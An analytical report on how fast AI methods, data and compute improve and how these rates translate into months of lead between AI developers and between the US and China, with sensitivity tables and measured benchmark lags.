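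Ho and colleagues used updated data in the published version, which has almost the same central estimate as the preprint but a much wider interval. The 2–6x range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* matches the preprint's narrower interval, so anyone who quotes it gives the estimate more precision than Ho and colleagues now do.

The estimate is uncertain partly because training runs grew while methods improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Extrapolating the trend gives a 22,000-fold gain from better methods between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The estimate also ends in 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reasoning models.

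Parker Whitfill, co-author of a later estimate, raised a more basic objection, to the assumption that every developer's methods are equally good at any given date. If the developers with the best methods also have the most compute, some of the effect of those methods will be attributed to compute, and a will come out too low. If the developers with less compute have the better methods, a will come out too high. Anson Ho reported for Epoch AI in February 2026 that Whitfill argued the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. If that applies to the exponential rate, 3x a year becomes about 1.13x. Ho called the rebuttal "potentially quite a devastating" one.

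### Catching up and pushing the frontier

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to two rates. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods improve the best models at a fixed amount of compute. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A follower's lag depends on catch-up progress, since the lag ends when the follower matches a model the leader already has.

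Distillation shows why the rates can differ. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That is a roughly thirtyfold reduction for anyone who wants a model about as good as BERT. But distillation doesn't help a developer who wants a model better than any that exists, because there is no teacher to learn from. Part of the reduction also comes from not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

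A follower also has the advantage of knowing that the capability is achievable, and it may have some idea how the leader did it. But frontier developers get some improvements that matter only in very large training runs, and a follower may be unable to use those improvements.

Catch-up progress is easier to measure than progress at the frontier. Researchers can measure it by picking a capability level, finding the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitting a line to those models' compute over time. Measuring frontier progress properly would require knowing how well an old method would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave it at the time.

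In December 2025, Aaron Scher, who works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen for models released since 2023. Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks, and drew a separate trend line for each capability level. The compute needed fell 16x a year on the median line. An average weighted by how much Scher trusted each line gave 57x a year, usually rounded to 60x. At those rates, the compute needed for a capability halves every two to three months.

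The individual lines fall at very different rates. One fell by a factor of 2 a year, but it had only two models on it, released five weeks apart. Another, with six models released over seven months, fell by a factor of 30,000. Adding Grok 4 widens the range further. By the figures Epoch AI used, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 a month later, with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

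Such lines can mislead when the first model to reach a level used its compute wastefully, because any competent successor then makes progress look extremely fast. Scher checked this by removing Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that critics regard as inefficient. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, while the median stayed at 16x. These two models therefore don't explain the result, but the gap between 16x and 57x shows that the estimate depends heavily on how the results are weighted.

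Newer models may also have been trained more for the benchmarks. Reasoning models use much of their compute when answering questions, so training compute captures less of the compute needed to get an answer. Scher's forecast, which also draws on other evidence, is catch-up progress of about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

### Anson Ho's estimate of 10x

Two months later, Ho collected the existing estimates for Epoch AI and made a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Unlike the 2024 figure, this estimate counts all training compute and includes post-training improvements.

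The other estimates that Ho lists vary with the method as much as with the subject. Whitfill and two co-authors estimated 3x a year in 2025, with an interval of 2x to 40x. A 2025 paper by Ho and others got 6x from its main method, about 10x from comparing models directly and 20x from a standard regression.

A simple comparison of two models gives a lower figure than Ho's best guess. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the way MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute to estimate that methods improved by 2–5x a year between the two models.

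Post-training is the least certain part. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for it, so nobody can fit a reliable trend. Anthropic gave no reasoning for its informal estimate of 3x a year. The roughly tenfold saving from early reasoning models was a single jump, so it is little help in predicting how often others will follow.

Ho is also wary of the 10x figure because it implies a very large gain over longer periods. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, DeepSeek's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models are built in broadly similar ways. Either the true rate was much lower for most of that period, or much of the gain came from something other than a long series of inventions. Ho considers two such possible sources, improvements that grow with scale and better data.

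### Improvements that depend on scale

On a chart of capability against compute, a method that cuts the compute needed by the same factor in every training run shifts the line sideways. A scale-dependent improvement, which cuts compute by a larger factor in larger runs, makes the line steeper.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training language models with older and newer methods at several sizes and comparing how much compute each method needed. Most innovations, tested individually, saved little compute, and the saving was about the same at every scale. Two changes made up most of the total saving. The larger was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text in sequence, to the transformer. The other was "Chinchilla" rebalancing, which uses more training text for each parameter.

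Epoch AI reports that a modern transformer matched an LSTM with 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and with 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the saving by about 2.6. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the combined saving from all the changes is over 20,000-fold, or 2.23x a year.

The earlier statistical estimates could easily have missed this. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer's compute saving barely grew over a thousandfold increase in compute, from 6.6x at 10²² FLOP to 7.2x at 10²⁵ FLOP. But their model assumed that the transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every size, so it could hardly have shown a saving that grows quickly with scale.

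The experiments also have a serious weakness in their small scale. The largest used 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs used even less, so the result for 10²³ FLOP is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The team also took its figure for data improvements from other work and left out post-training, so 2.23x is hard to compare with Ho's 10x, which covers more. Scale-dependent improvements also can't easily explain the capability gains Ho saw in the year to early 2026, when training compute grew little.

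#### What this means for a follower with less compute

If a method saves more compute in larger runs, the leader gains more from it than the follower. A developer with ten times a rival's compute would gain 2.6 times as much when both switched from LSTMs to transformers, based on the transformer's measured savings. The gap between them would widen from 10x to 26x, measured by the compute each would need to match its transformer results with LSTMs.

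Even so, once both developers use transformers, they are on the same line, and the follower needs only as much compute as the leader actually used to match the leader's model. The lag grows only because the follower hopes to match it with a smaller run, using methods that appear in the meantime, and those methods save less compute in smaller runs. The formula should therefore use the value of a at the follower's scale.

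Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how much the compute saved by new methods might vary with scale. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. When the company applies the new methods to a run of only 10²⁵ FLOP, the result matches a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old ones, so the reduction at that scale is a factor of 2.5.

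For a tenfold compute ratio, with compute growing 5x a year and methods spreading at once, the lag is 9.8 months at a = 3.3 and 10.9 months at a = 2.5. The difference is only about a month because the follower's own compute is growing too. The choice of a matters much more for a group whose compute doesn't grow. With a tenth of the leader's compute, such a group would need 2.1 years at a = 3 but 2.9 years at a = 2.23, and its true rate of improvement could be lower still if its runs are far below 10²³ FLOP.

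Davidson suspects that the "10x a year" people hear about from AI companies is the first kind of calculation, made at the scale of the newest model. If so, the figure is somewhat too high for a follower. The overstatement should be small if companies compare models a few months apart, since training runs don't grow much in that time. It would be larger for a follower with a hundredth of the compute.

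Scale-dependence also makes a depend on g. The formula for effective compute adds the two growth rates as if they were independent, but if much of the efficiency gain comes from using the same few methods in larger runs, efficiency will improve more slowly when the runs stop growing. A forecast that lowers g but keeps a fixed would then underestimate the lag.

### How much of the progress is data

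Ho's other explanation is that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. The 2024 estimate couldn't separate the two, because a model that learns more from each token may have a better algorithm or better text. Ho credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for data. Millidge points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it now written by other models and aimed at the tasks the developers care about. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

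In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of training recipe and text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing loss would have been unfair when the training texts differed.

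Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7, in training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding them up explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplied together, they come to about 44x, or 1.9x a year, and data accounts for roughly two-thirds of that on a logarithmic scale. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, researchers could use scrapes of the whole web and train a separate model to pick out the most useful pages.

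The annual rate is close to the 2.23x from the scaling experiments, and both are well below 10x. But this experiment covered only public methods and pretraining, and the largest known training run used about 50 million times as much compute. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering probably helps small models most, because they have little room for useless text, while large models can absorb almost everything. Filtering too strictly also means training on the same text many times. Patel and Han also think efficiency measures undervalue the work on models, because much of it went into keeping very large runs from failing.

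Architectural improvements like the transformer save more compute in large runs, so they favor the leader. If data filtering saves more in small runs, it favors a follower with less compute, who can also download the public data collections for free. Nobody has measured either effect at the scale of current frontier models, so it isn't clear which is larger. A follower may find it harder to get the private data that leading companies now buy, such as solved problems from human experts and practice environments for reinforcement learning.

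Data progress may not continue at the same rate either. People aren't producing another internet's worth of data, and filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much. Once filtering reaches that limit, further gains will depend on synthetic data, which the experiment didn't test.

### Which value to use

| Estimate | What it covers | Progress per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public data and models, small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.9x | None given |
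| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly model design, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP | 2.23x | None given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5–64x |
| Whitfill and co-authors, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3x | 2–40x |
| Ho and others, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2–50x across model families |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10x | 2–50x |
| Scher's forecast, 2025 | Catch-up, including post-training | 20x | 2–200x |

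The higher figures include post-training and better data, which a follower can use, so 10x is a more natural central value than 3x for estimating when a follower will match a released model. But the 10x figure is one researcher's judgement from weak evidence, and 3x is well inside the interval. For comparing pretraining alone, 3x is still reasonable.

The higher values make two mistakes likely. Scher's data include models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones, so a rate from those data already includes some of the saving from distillation, and subtracting a separate distillation term from the lag would count that part twice. The lines also run through the most efficient models released, so they can leave out a follower's delay in getting methods. If a follower is less efficient than the best developer in the field, the formula has to include that delay separately.

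### The faster fall in loss since February 2026

All these estimates use models released by early 2026 at the latest. OpenAI's record of its own pretraining suggests that something changed after that. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham's finding for METR that loss fell seven times faster is based on 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code.

The factor of seven depends on how the lines are drawn. METR now gives a range of 4x to 10x, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Even 4x would be a notable change. If compute and methods had kept improving at steady rates, then under the usual scaling laws loss would have fallen by less each year, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of compute.

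But METR found no matching change in capability. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index bends upward in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more text before answering. The indexes reflect both abilities, whereas pretraining loss reflects only the first. OpenAI may have made most of its earlier gains in the second ability and its recent gains in the first, so that total capability kept rising at a steady rate. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

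OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, an older pair of models, fit the explanation well. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Someone judging only by loss would have concluded that OpenAI had made no progress between the two models.

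The flat period before 2026 may be partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and that the record may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, which would make the later models look worse than they were. But Mowshowitz doubts that measurement problems explain the overall shape.

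#### A two-year backlog

gw's explanation is a two-year backlog at OpenAI, which gw thinks METR should have considered, and the dates give it some support. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research paying off at once. The line bends at almost exactly that point. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for another, larger run.

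If gw is right, the fast rate will end when the backlog runs out, and the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to future progress than the rate since February. gw considers this the leading explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's pretraining loss curve in return, providing a partial test of gw's explanation. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also began falling faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that OpenAI's loss had been nearly flat, while Anthropic's had kept falling. This fits gw's explanation, which predicts a smaller speedup at a company without a long pause. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss began falling faster at all. The two companies used different test data, so the slopes of their curves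 can't be compared.

Kaplan considers loss an incomplete measure of what makes models capable because, in Anthropic's experience, large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index with almost no change in loss. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research, including for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

None of this gives a new value for a. Converting the fall in loss into a compute saving requires knowing how much compute each model used and how OpenAI's loss on this code responds to compute, and the company has published neither. Larger runs, better methods and better data could each account for part of the fall. The capability indexes also show no break, so there isn't yet a good reason to use a higher value of a for late 2026 than for 2025.

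### What faster progress would do to a lead

If a did rise and stayed high, whether leads got shorter would depend on how soon the leader's methods reached the follower. The table shows the lag for a tenfold compute ratio when compute grows 5x a year, first with a at 3 and then at 10.

| Diffusion delay | Lag at a = 3 | Lag at a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 months | 7.1 months |
| 6 months | 12.6 months | 10.6 months |
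| 12 months | 15.1 months | 14.1 months |
| 17.2 months | 17.2 months | 17.2 months |
| 24 months | 19.9 months | 21.2 months |

Faster progress helps a follower that gets new methods quickly, because it soon needs much less compute to match the leader's present model. If new methods take a year to reach the follower, faster progress shortens the lag by only one month. With a delay longer than 17.2 months, faster progress lengthens the lag, because the methods the follower lacks are increasingly valuable.

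The table assumes the improvements eventually reach both sides. If instead the leader's methods improved 10x a year and the follower's only 3x, a follower whose methods are equally good today would go from 10.2 months behind to 15.5 months behind in a year.

Faster improvement in methods would also make each month of lead equal to a larger gap in effective compute. If compute grows 5x a year, a six-month lead is a 3.9x gap in effective compute when methods improve 3x a year, and a 7.1x gap when they improve 10x a year. A follower could therefore be fewer months behind than before and still face a larger gap in capability.

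## How far the answer moves with the inputs

Estimates of how fast methods improve run from about 2x to 50x a year, and published compute ratios for the same two rivals can differ by a factor of two. The table shows how the lead in months changes across six compute ratios and five growth rates, assuming no diffusion delay.

| Compute ratio (R) | 2.5x a year | 4x a year | 5x a year | 15x a year | 50x a year |
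|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 30.2 | 19.9 | 17.2 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 44.5 | 29.4 | 25.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 60.3 | 39.9 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 14.1 |

The columns for 2.5x, 4x and 5x give leads in computing power. Sales of AI chips grow about 2.5x a year, OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4x a year, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year. The columns for 15x and 50x give leads in capability. They multiply the 5x yearly growth in training compute by a 3x or 10x yearly improvement in methods.

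A tenfold ratio gives a lead of seven to 30 months, depending on what the trailing side has to match. A country that buys a tenth as many chips as its rival needs 30 months to reach the rival's present rate of buying. A developer whose largest training run is a tenth the size of the leader's needs 17 months to train at that scale. It could match the leader's present model in seven months if it got new methods immediately and they improved 10x a year.

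Scott Alexander gives a lead of one to two years for a tenfold advantage. Eight of the table's thirty entries fall in that range, with ratios from 5 to 100. His Astral Codex Ten post adds that China hopes to hold the gap to one or two years, rather than four or five, by smuggling chips and copying technology. Only one entry in the table is that long, and it uses a hundredfold ratio in chip sales.

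### Why errors in the growth rate shrink

The growth factor rises 20-fold from the left column to the right, but the lead falls only by a factor of 4.3, because the formula divides by the logarithm of the growth factor. Raising a from 3 to 10, with g = 5, more than triples the growth of effective compute, from 15x a year to 50x. The logarithm rises by only 44%, from 2.71 to 3.91, so a tenfold compute lead falls from 10.2 months to 7.1.

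For small errors there is a simple rule:

percentage error in the lead ≈ percentage error in the growth factor / ln (growth factor)

Overestimating the compute ratio makes the lead too long, while overestimating growth makes it too short. A growth factor that is 10% too high shortens the lead by about 2% if the true rate is 50x a year, 6% if it is 5x and 9% if it is 2.5x.

The damping is strong for effective compute and weak for chips. It disappears near a growth factor of 2.7, where the natural logarithm equals 1, and below that the formula magnifies errors. If chip sales grew 2x a year instead of 2.5x, a tenfold lead would lengthen from 30 months to 40. Cutting the growth of training runs by the same amount, from 5x to 4.5x, adds only 1.2 months. An accurate growth rate therefore matters more when comparing chip stocks or budgets than when comparing models.

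### Errors in the compute ratio

Overestimating R by a factor of two adds the same number of months to every lead in a column. The error equals the value in the row for R = 2, which is 9.1 months for chip sales, 5.2 for training runs and 2.1 for effective compute growing 50x a year.

At 5x a year, those 5.2 months are 15% of the lead from a hundredfold ratio, 30% of the lead from a tenfold ratio and 43% of the lead from a fivefold ratio. They exceed the entire lead from a ratio of 1.5. An analyst who estimates 1.5 when the true ratio is 0.75 will report that a developer is three months ahead when it is two months behind.

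Disagreements over national chip stocks can be fairly small. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts the American advantage between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, which is a lead of 29 to 33 months at growth of 2.5x a year. The inputs are much less certain than that range suggests. AI Frontiers reports that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000.

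Even a fourfold disagreement about Huawei has a limited effect, because the company provides only part of China's computing power. By the Institute for Progress comparison, Huawei's best chip has about three-quarters of the processing power of an Nvidia H200, which calculates as fast as an H100. The disputed 600,000 chips are therefore equivalent to at most about 450,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling implies a Chinese total equivalent to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the dispute changes R by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. At 2.5x a year, that changes the lead by about three months.

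Changing what analysts count can affect the answer more. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025. That ratio of 3.1 gives a lead of only 15 months in the same column. But the ratio doesn't weight chips by speed, and CSIS expects the gap in computing power to be larger.

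#### Ratios between two estimated training runs

Ratios between individual models are often far less certain. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. A ratio between two models includes the errors in both estimates. If the errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares, so when they are equal, the ratio's error on that scale is about 1.4 times as large as either one.

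| Class of both estimates | Error in each | Error in the ratio | Error in the lead at 5x a year | Error in the lead at 50x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | 4.7x | ±12 months | ±5 months |
| Likely | 10x | 26x | ±24 months | ±10 months |
| Speculative | 31x | 130x | ±36 months | ±15 months |

Grok 4's calculated 15-month lead over GPT-5 in training compute depends on two speculative figures, so the true value could be anywhere from a 51-month lead to a 21-month lag. The compute figures alone therefore can't establish which model had the larger training run.

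These intervals may be too wide. Epoch AI assigns each model a single class, based on the most uncertain of its training compute, parameter count and amount of training data, so the compute estimate may be more precise than its class suggests. Errors in the two estimates can also cancel. If an analyst assumes that both developers ran their chips at 40% of peak speed and both managed 30%, the estimates are too high by the same factor and the ratio is still right. Still, a lead calculated from two models with undisclosed training details is a rough guess, even with a better growth rate.

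### Better methods and how fast they spread

The table shows the lead a tenfold compute ratio gives when training compute grows 5x a year, using Anson Ho's estimate for Epoch AI of 10x a year (interval 2x to 50x).

| Progress in methods (a) | No delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 12.0 months | 13.8 months | 15.6 months |
| 10x a year | 7.1 months | 10.6 months | 14.1 months |
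| 50x a year | 5.0 months | 9.3 months | 13.5 months |

With no delay, raising a from 2 to 50, a factor of 25, shortens the lead from 12.0 months to 5.0, a factor of 2.4. Going from 2 to 10 removes 4.9 months, while going from 10 to 50 removes only 2.1. More extreme values don't change the lead much. At 200x a year, the top of Aaron Scher's interval, the lead is 4.0 months. If Parker Whitfill's objection applies in full and the true rate is only about 1.13x a year, the lead is 16 months, close to the 17.2 months for raw compute.

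With a delay of one year, varying a across Ho's whole interval changes the lead by only two months, because faster progress also makes the methods the follower lacks more valuable. A better estimate of a would therefore help little, but finding out whether the delay was three months or twelve would help a great deal, since each month of delay adds 0.6 months to the lead at a = 10.

The lead may be longer than a year. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute required for a given capability differed by up to 61x between developers. At a = 10, a leader with an advantage that large would be 21 months ahead in methods, and the follower's lag would grow by 12.6 months. This was the widest gap in their data, so it is an extreme case for two companies near the frontier.

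### Which inputs matter most

The result depends most on which quantity is compared. A tenfold lead is 23 months shorter if it is in effective compute growing 50x a year rather than in chip sales. This isn't really an uncertainty, because the analyst can decide which question to answer, but confusing the two quantities distorts the result more than most measurement errors do.

Changing the remaining inputs one at a time shows which ones affect the answer most. The starting point is R = 10, g = 5, a = 10 and a six-month delay, which give a capability lead of 10.6 months.

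| Input | Range tried | Lead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio, from two "confident" estimates | 2.1 to 47 | 5.8 to 15.4 months | 9.5 months |
| Diffusion delay | 0 to 12 months | 7.1 to 14.1 months | 7.1 months |
| Progress in methods | 50x to 2x a year | 9.3 to 13.8 months | 4.6 months |
| Compute ratio, within a factor of two | 5 to 20 | 8.5 to 12.7 months | 4.3 months |
| Growth of training compute | 6x to 3.5x a year | 10.1 to 11.7 months | 1.5 months |

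The compute ratio appears twice because its rank depends on the evidence. If both developers have published enough detail to estimate the ratio within a factor of two, it affects the answer less than the diffusion delay does; otherwise it ranks first. The growth of training compute ranks last, though it gets most of the attention in discussions of the formula.

It matters more for a lead in raw compute, where the same range gives 15 to 22 months for a tenfold ratio. A factor-of-two error in the ratio still changes the lead more, giving a range of 12 to 22 months.

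The ranking also changes when rivals have similar amounts of compute, because the lead then depends mostly on who gets new methods first. With R = 2 and a six-month delay, the lead is 5.7 months at a = 10, and varying a from 2 to 50 changes it by only about a third of a month. Varying the delay from zero to a year raises the lead from 2.1 months to 9.2.

None of this applies to how much a developer would slow down if it lost most of its compute. A LessWrong post, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, models a tenfold cut in the compute a company uses for experiments, automated researchers and training. In the model, progress becomes about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut is permanent and hardware doesn't grow afterwards, whereas the lead formula assumes that the follower's compute keeps growing. The uncertainty in the slowdown comes mainly from the current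 rate of software progress, which ranks low in the table above.

### Why comparisons between policies are firmer

When two leads have the same denominator, it cancels:

lead with ratio R₁ / lead with ratio R₂ = ln R₁ / ln R₂

A fall from a tenfold advantage to a twofold one therefore removes 70% of the lead at any growth rate. In the table of leads, the lead drops from 30.2 months to 9.1 at 2.5x a year, and from 7.1 months to 2.1 at 50x.

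In the current dispute over chip exports, Representative John Moolenaar wants the United States to approve chip sales to China only while it has at least ten times China's computing power, according to AI Frontiers. The article suggests a target of around 8 or 9 to 1. A ratio of 8 keeps 90% of the lead from a ratio of 10, and a ratio of 9 keeps 95%. At 2.5x a year, the difference between 8 and 10 is 2.9 months. That is less than the 3.8 months between the low and high estimates of the present ratio, so officials could disagree more about whether they had met the target than about what it should be.

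The Institute for Progress found a similar effect when it estimated how unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 would change the American advantage in computing power added during 2026. The result depended on whether American companies could use 4-bit calculations.

| Calculations | Ban, no smuggling | H200 sales, low Chinese demand | Share of lead kept | H200 sales, high Chinese demand | Share of lead kept |
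|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 21x | 4.0x | 46% | 1.3x | 9% |
| 4-bit | 49x | 6.7x | 49% | 2.1x | 19% |

The choice of 8-bit or 4-bit figures barely affects the share of the lead that remains if Chinese demand is low. The choice matters more if demand is high, because the ratios are then closer to 1, where small differences in the ratio change the share most.

The same method makes Alexander's comparison between safety laws and chip exports more precise. Adding 1–2% to the cost of training subtracts ln 1.01 to ln 1.02 from the numerator for the United States, while a drop in the chip ratio from 10x to 2x subtracts ln 5. The export policy therefore takes away 80 to 160 times as many months, whatever the growth rate. This assumes that the change in chips carries over fully to training runs. If the chip ratio needs its own, slower growth rate, the export policy takes away even more months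 by comparison.

A diffusion delay adds the same number of months to both leads, so the ratio between them is no longer fixed. With a = 3 and no delay, a drop from 10x to 2x leaves 30% of the lead, but with a six-month delay it leaves 44%. The loss is 7.1 months in both cases, so comparing the losses from two policies still works. That comparison fails if a policy also changes how quickly methods spread, for example by tightening security at the leading companies.

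### Reporting a lead

A lead in months is hard to interpret unless the estimate states what the ratio compares and at what date, such as the largest completed training runs in December 2026 or the chips in operation at the end of 2025. The estimate should also give the growth rate. For a lead in capability, it should add the assumed progress in methods and the assumed delay before those methods reach the follower, even if that delay is zero.

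The lead also depends on whether the gap is measured backward or forward, and a headline could truthfully use either number. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimates a backward gap in capability scores of about five months and a forward gap of 11 months, with a 90% interval of roughly 9 to 14 months.

A well-measured backward gap isn't enough to judge how long a leader could pause before a follower catches up. In Gan's example of a follower six months behind, the time to catch a halted leader falls from 12 months to 4.4 months if the follower has as much compute as the leader. A report meant to inform decisions about pausing should therefore include the follower's compute alongside the gap.

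The range should reflect all the uncertain inputs. Setting every input in the ranking table to its most or least favorable value at once, with the factor-of-two range for R, gives 3 to 23 months. That is too wide, because the errors are unlikely to all point the same way. Treating the errors as independent and combining them by the square root of the sum of squares gives roughly 6 to 16 months. Attaching a confidence percentage to this result would be misleading, because the inputs' ranges mix published intervals with judgement.

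A complete estimate might read: Developer A's largest training run used about ten times as much compute as developer B's, within a factor of two. If B's training compute grows 5x a year, methods improve 10x a year and B gets A's methods six months late, B will match A's current model in about 11 months, with a plausible range of 6 to 16 months.

For close rivals, the range may extend below zero, which means the supposed follower could be ahead. With compute growing 5x a year, a ratio of 1.5 that could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction gives a compute lead between minus 2 and plus 8 months. Reporting only "three months ahead" would hide the possibility of a negative lead.

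## Calculated leads compared with measured lags

The formula gave a capability lead of about 11 months for a tenfold compute ratio, assuming methods take six months to spread. Several groups have used test scores and release dates to measure the lags between real models, and most of the lags they found are shorter.

### How the ECI gives a lag

Epoch AI compared the best Chinese and American models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it took the highest score any Chinese model had reached and looked back to the last time the leading US model scored no higher. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time between the two dates. On average, Chinese models trailed by seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

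This backward lag depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops all at once. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first outscored GPT-4, which had come out in March 2023.

Small changes in the estimated scores can also move the lag by months. In the December 2025 data, the best Chinese model scored 145.3 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8. OpenAI had released o3 in April, so China was at least eight months behind. But when Epoch AI published new estimates for the same two models the following May, DeepSeek-V3.2 was only 0.8 points behind o3, within the one-point tolerance. By the same rule, China's lag in mid-December 2025 would have been about four months.

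SemiAnalysis, a research firm, used a different scale and found a lag close to the average for one pair of models. Its *are open models catching up* combines several benchmarks into one score and sets the best result of each period to 100. GPT-4o scores 95.5, and DeepSeek-V3, which came out seven months later, scores 94.1.

The seven-month average ends in December 2025. The closest update is Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models from January to late May 2026, which found an average lag of four months. This comparison is a reasonable substitute because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Epoch AI also changed the test. It resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. That standard is lenient, and requiring the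 open model's main score to be higher raises the average to six months.

Applying the older rule to the newer scores puts Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, about five months behind the leading US models when it came out in April 2026. So there is no clear sign that China's lag changed much in early 2026.

### Lags in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, a lag of about three months. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time since then.

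*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had already offered the model through its own service on 23 October. Counting from that date, Moonshot was 52 days behind, which is the better figure for comparing companies rather than open and closed weights. The lag also depends on the index used. Willison quotes a different Artificial Analysis score that put Kimi ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

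The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier and about three months behind Kimi. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to be the reason. Even a fairly long lag can have causes other than compute.

Lags in cybersecurity are somewhat longer. Barry estimates six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of the ECI built from security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores 160 on this index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

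The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own security tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built furniture.

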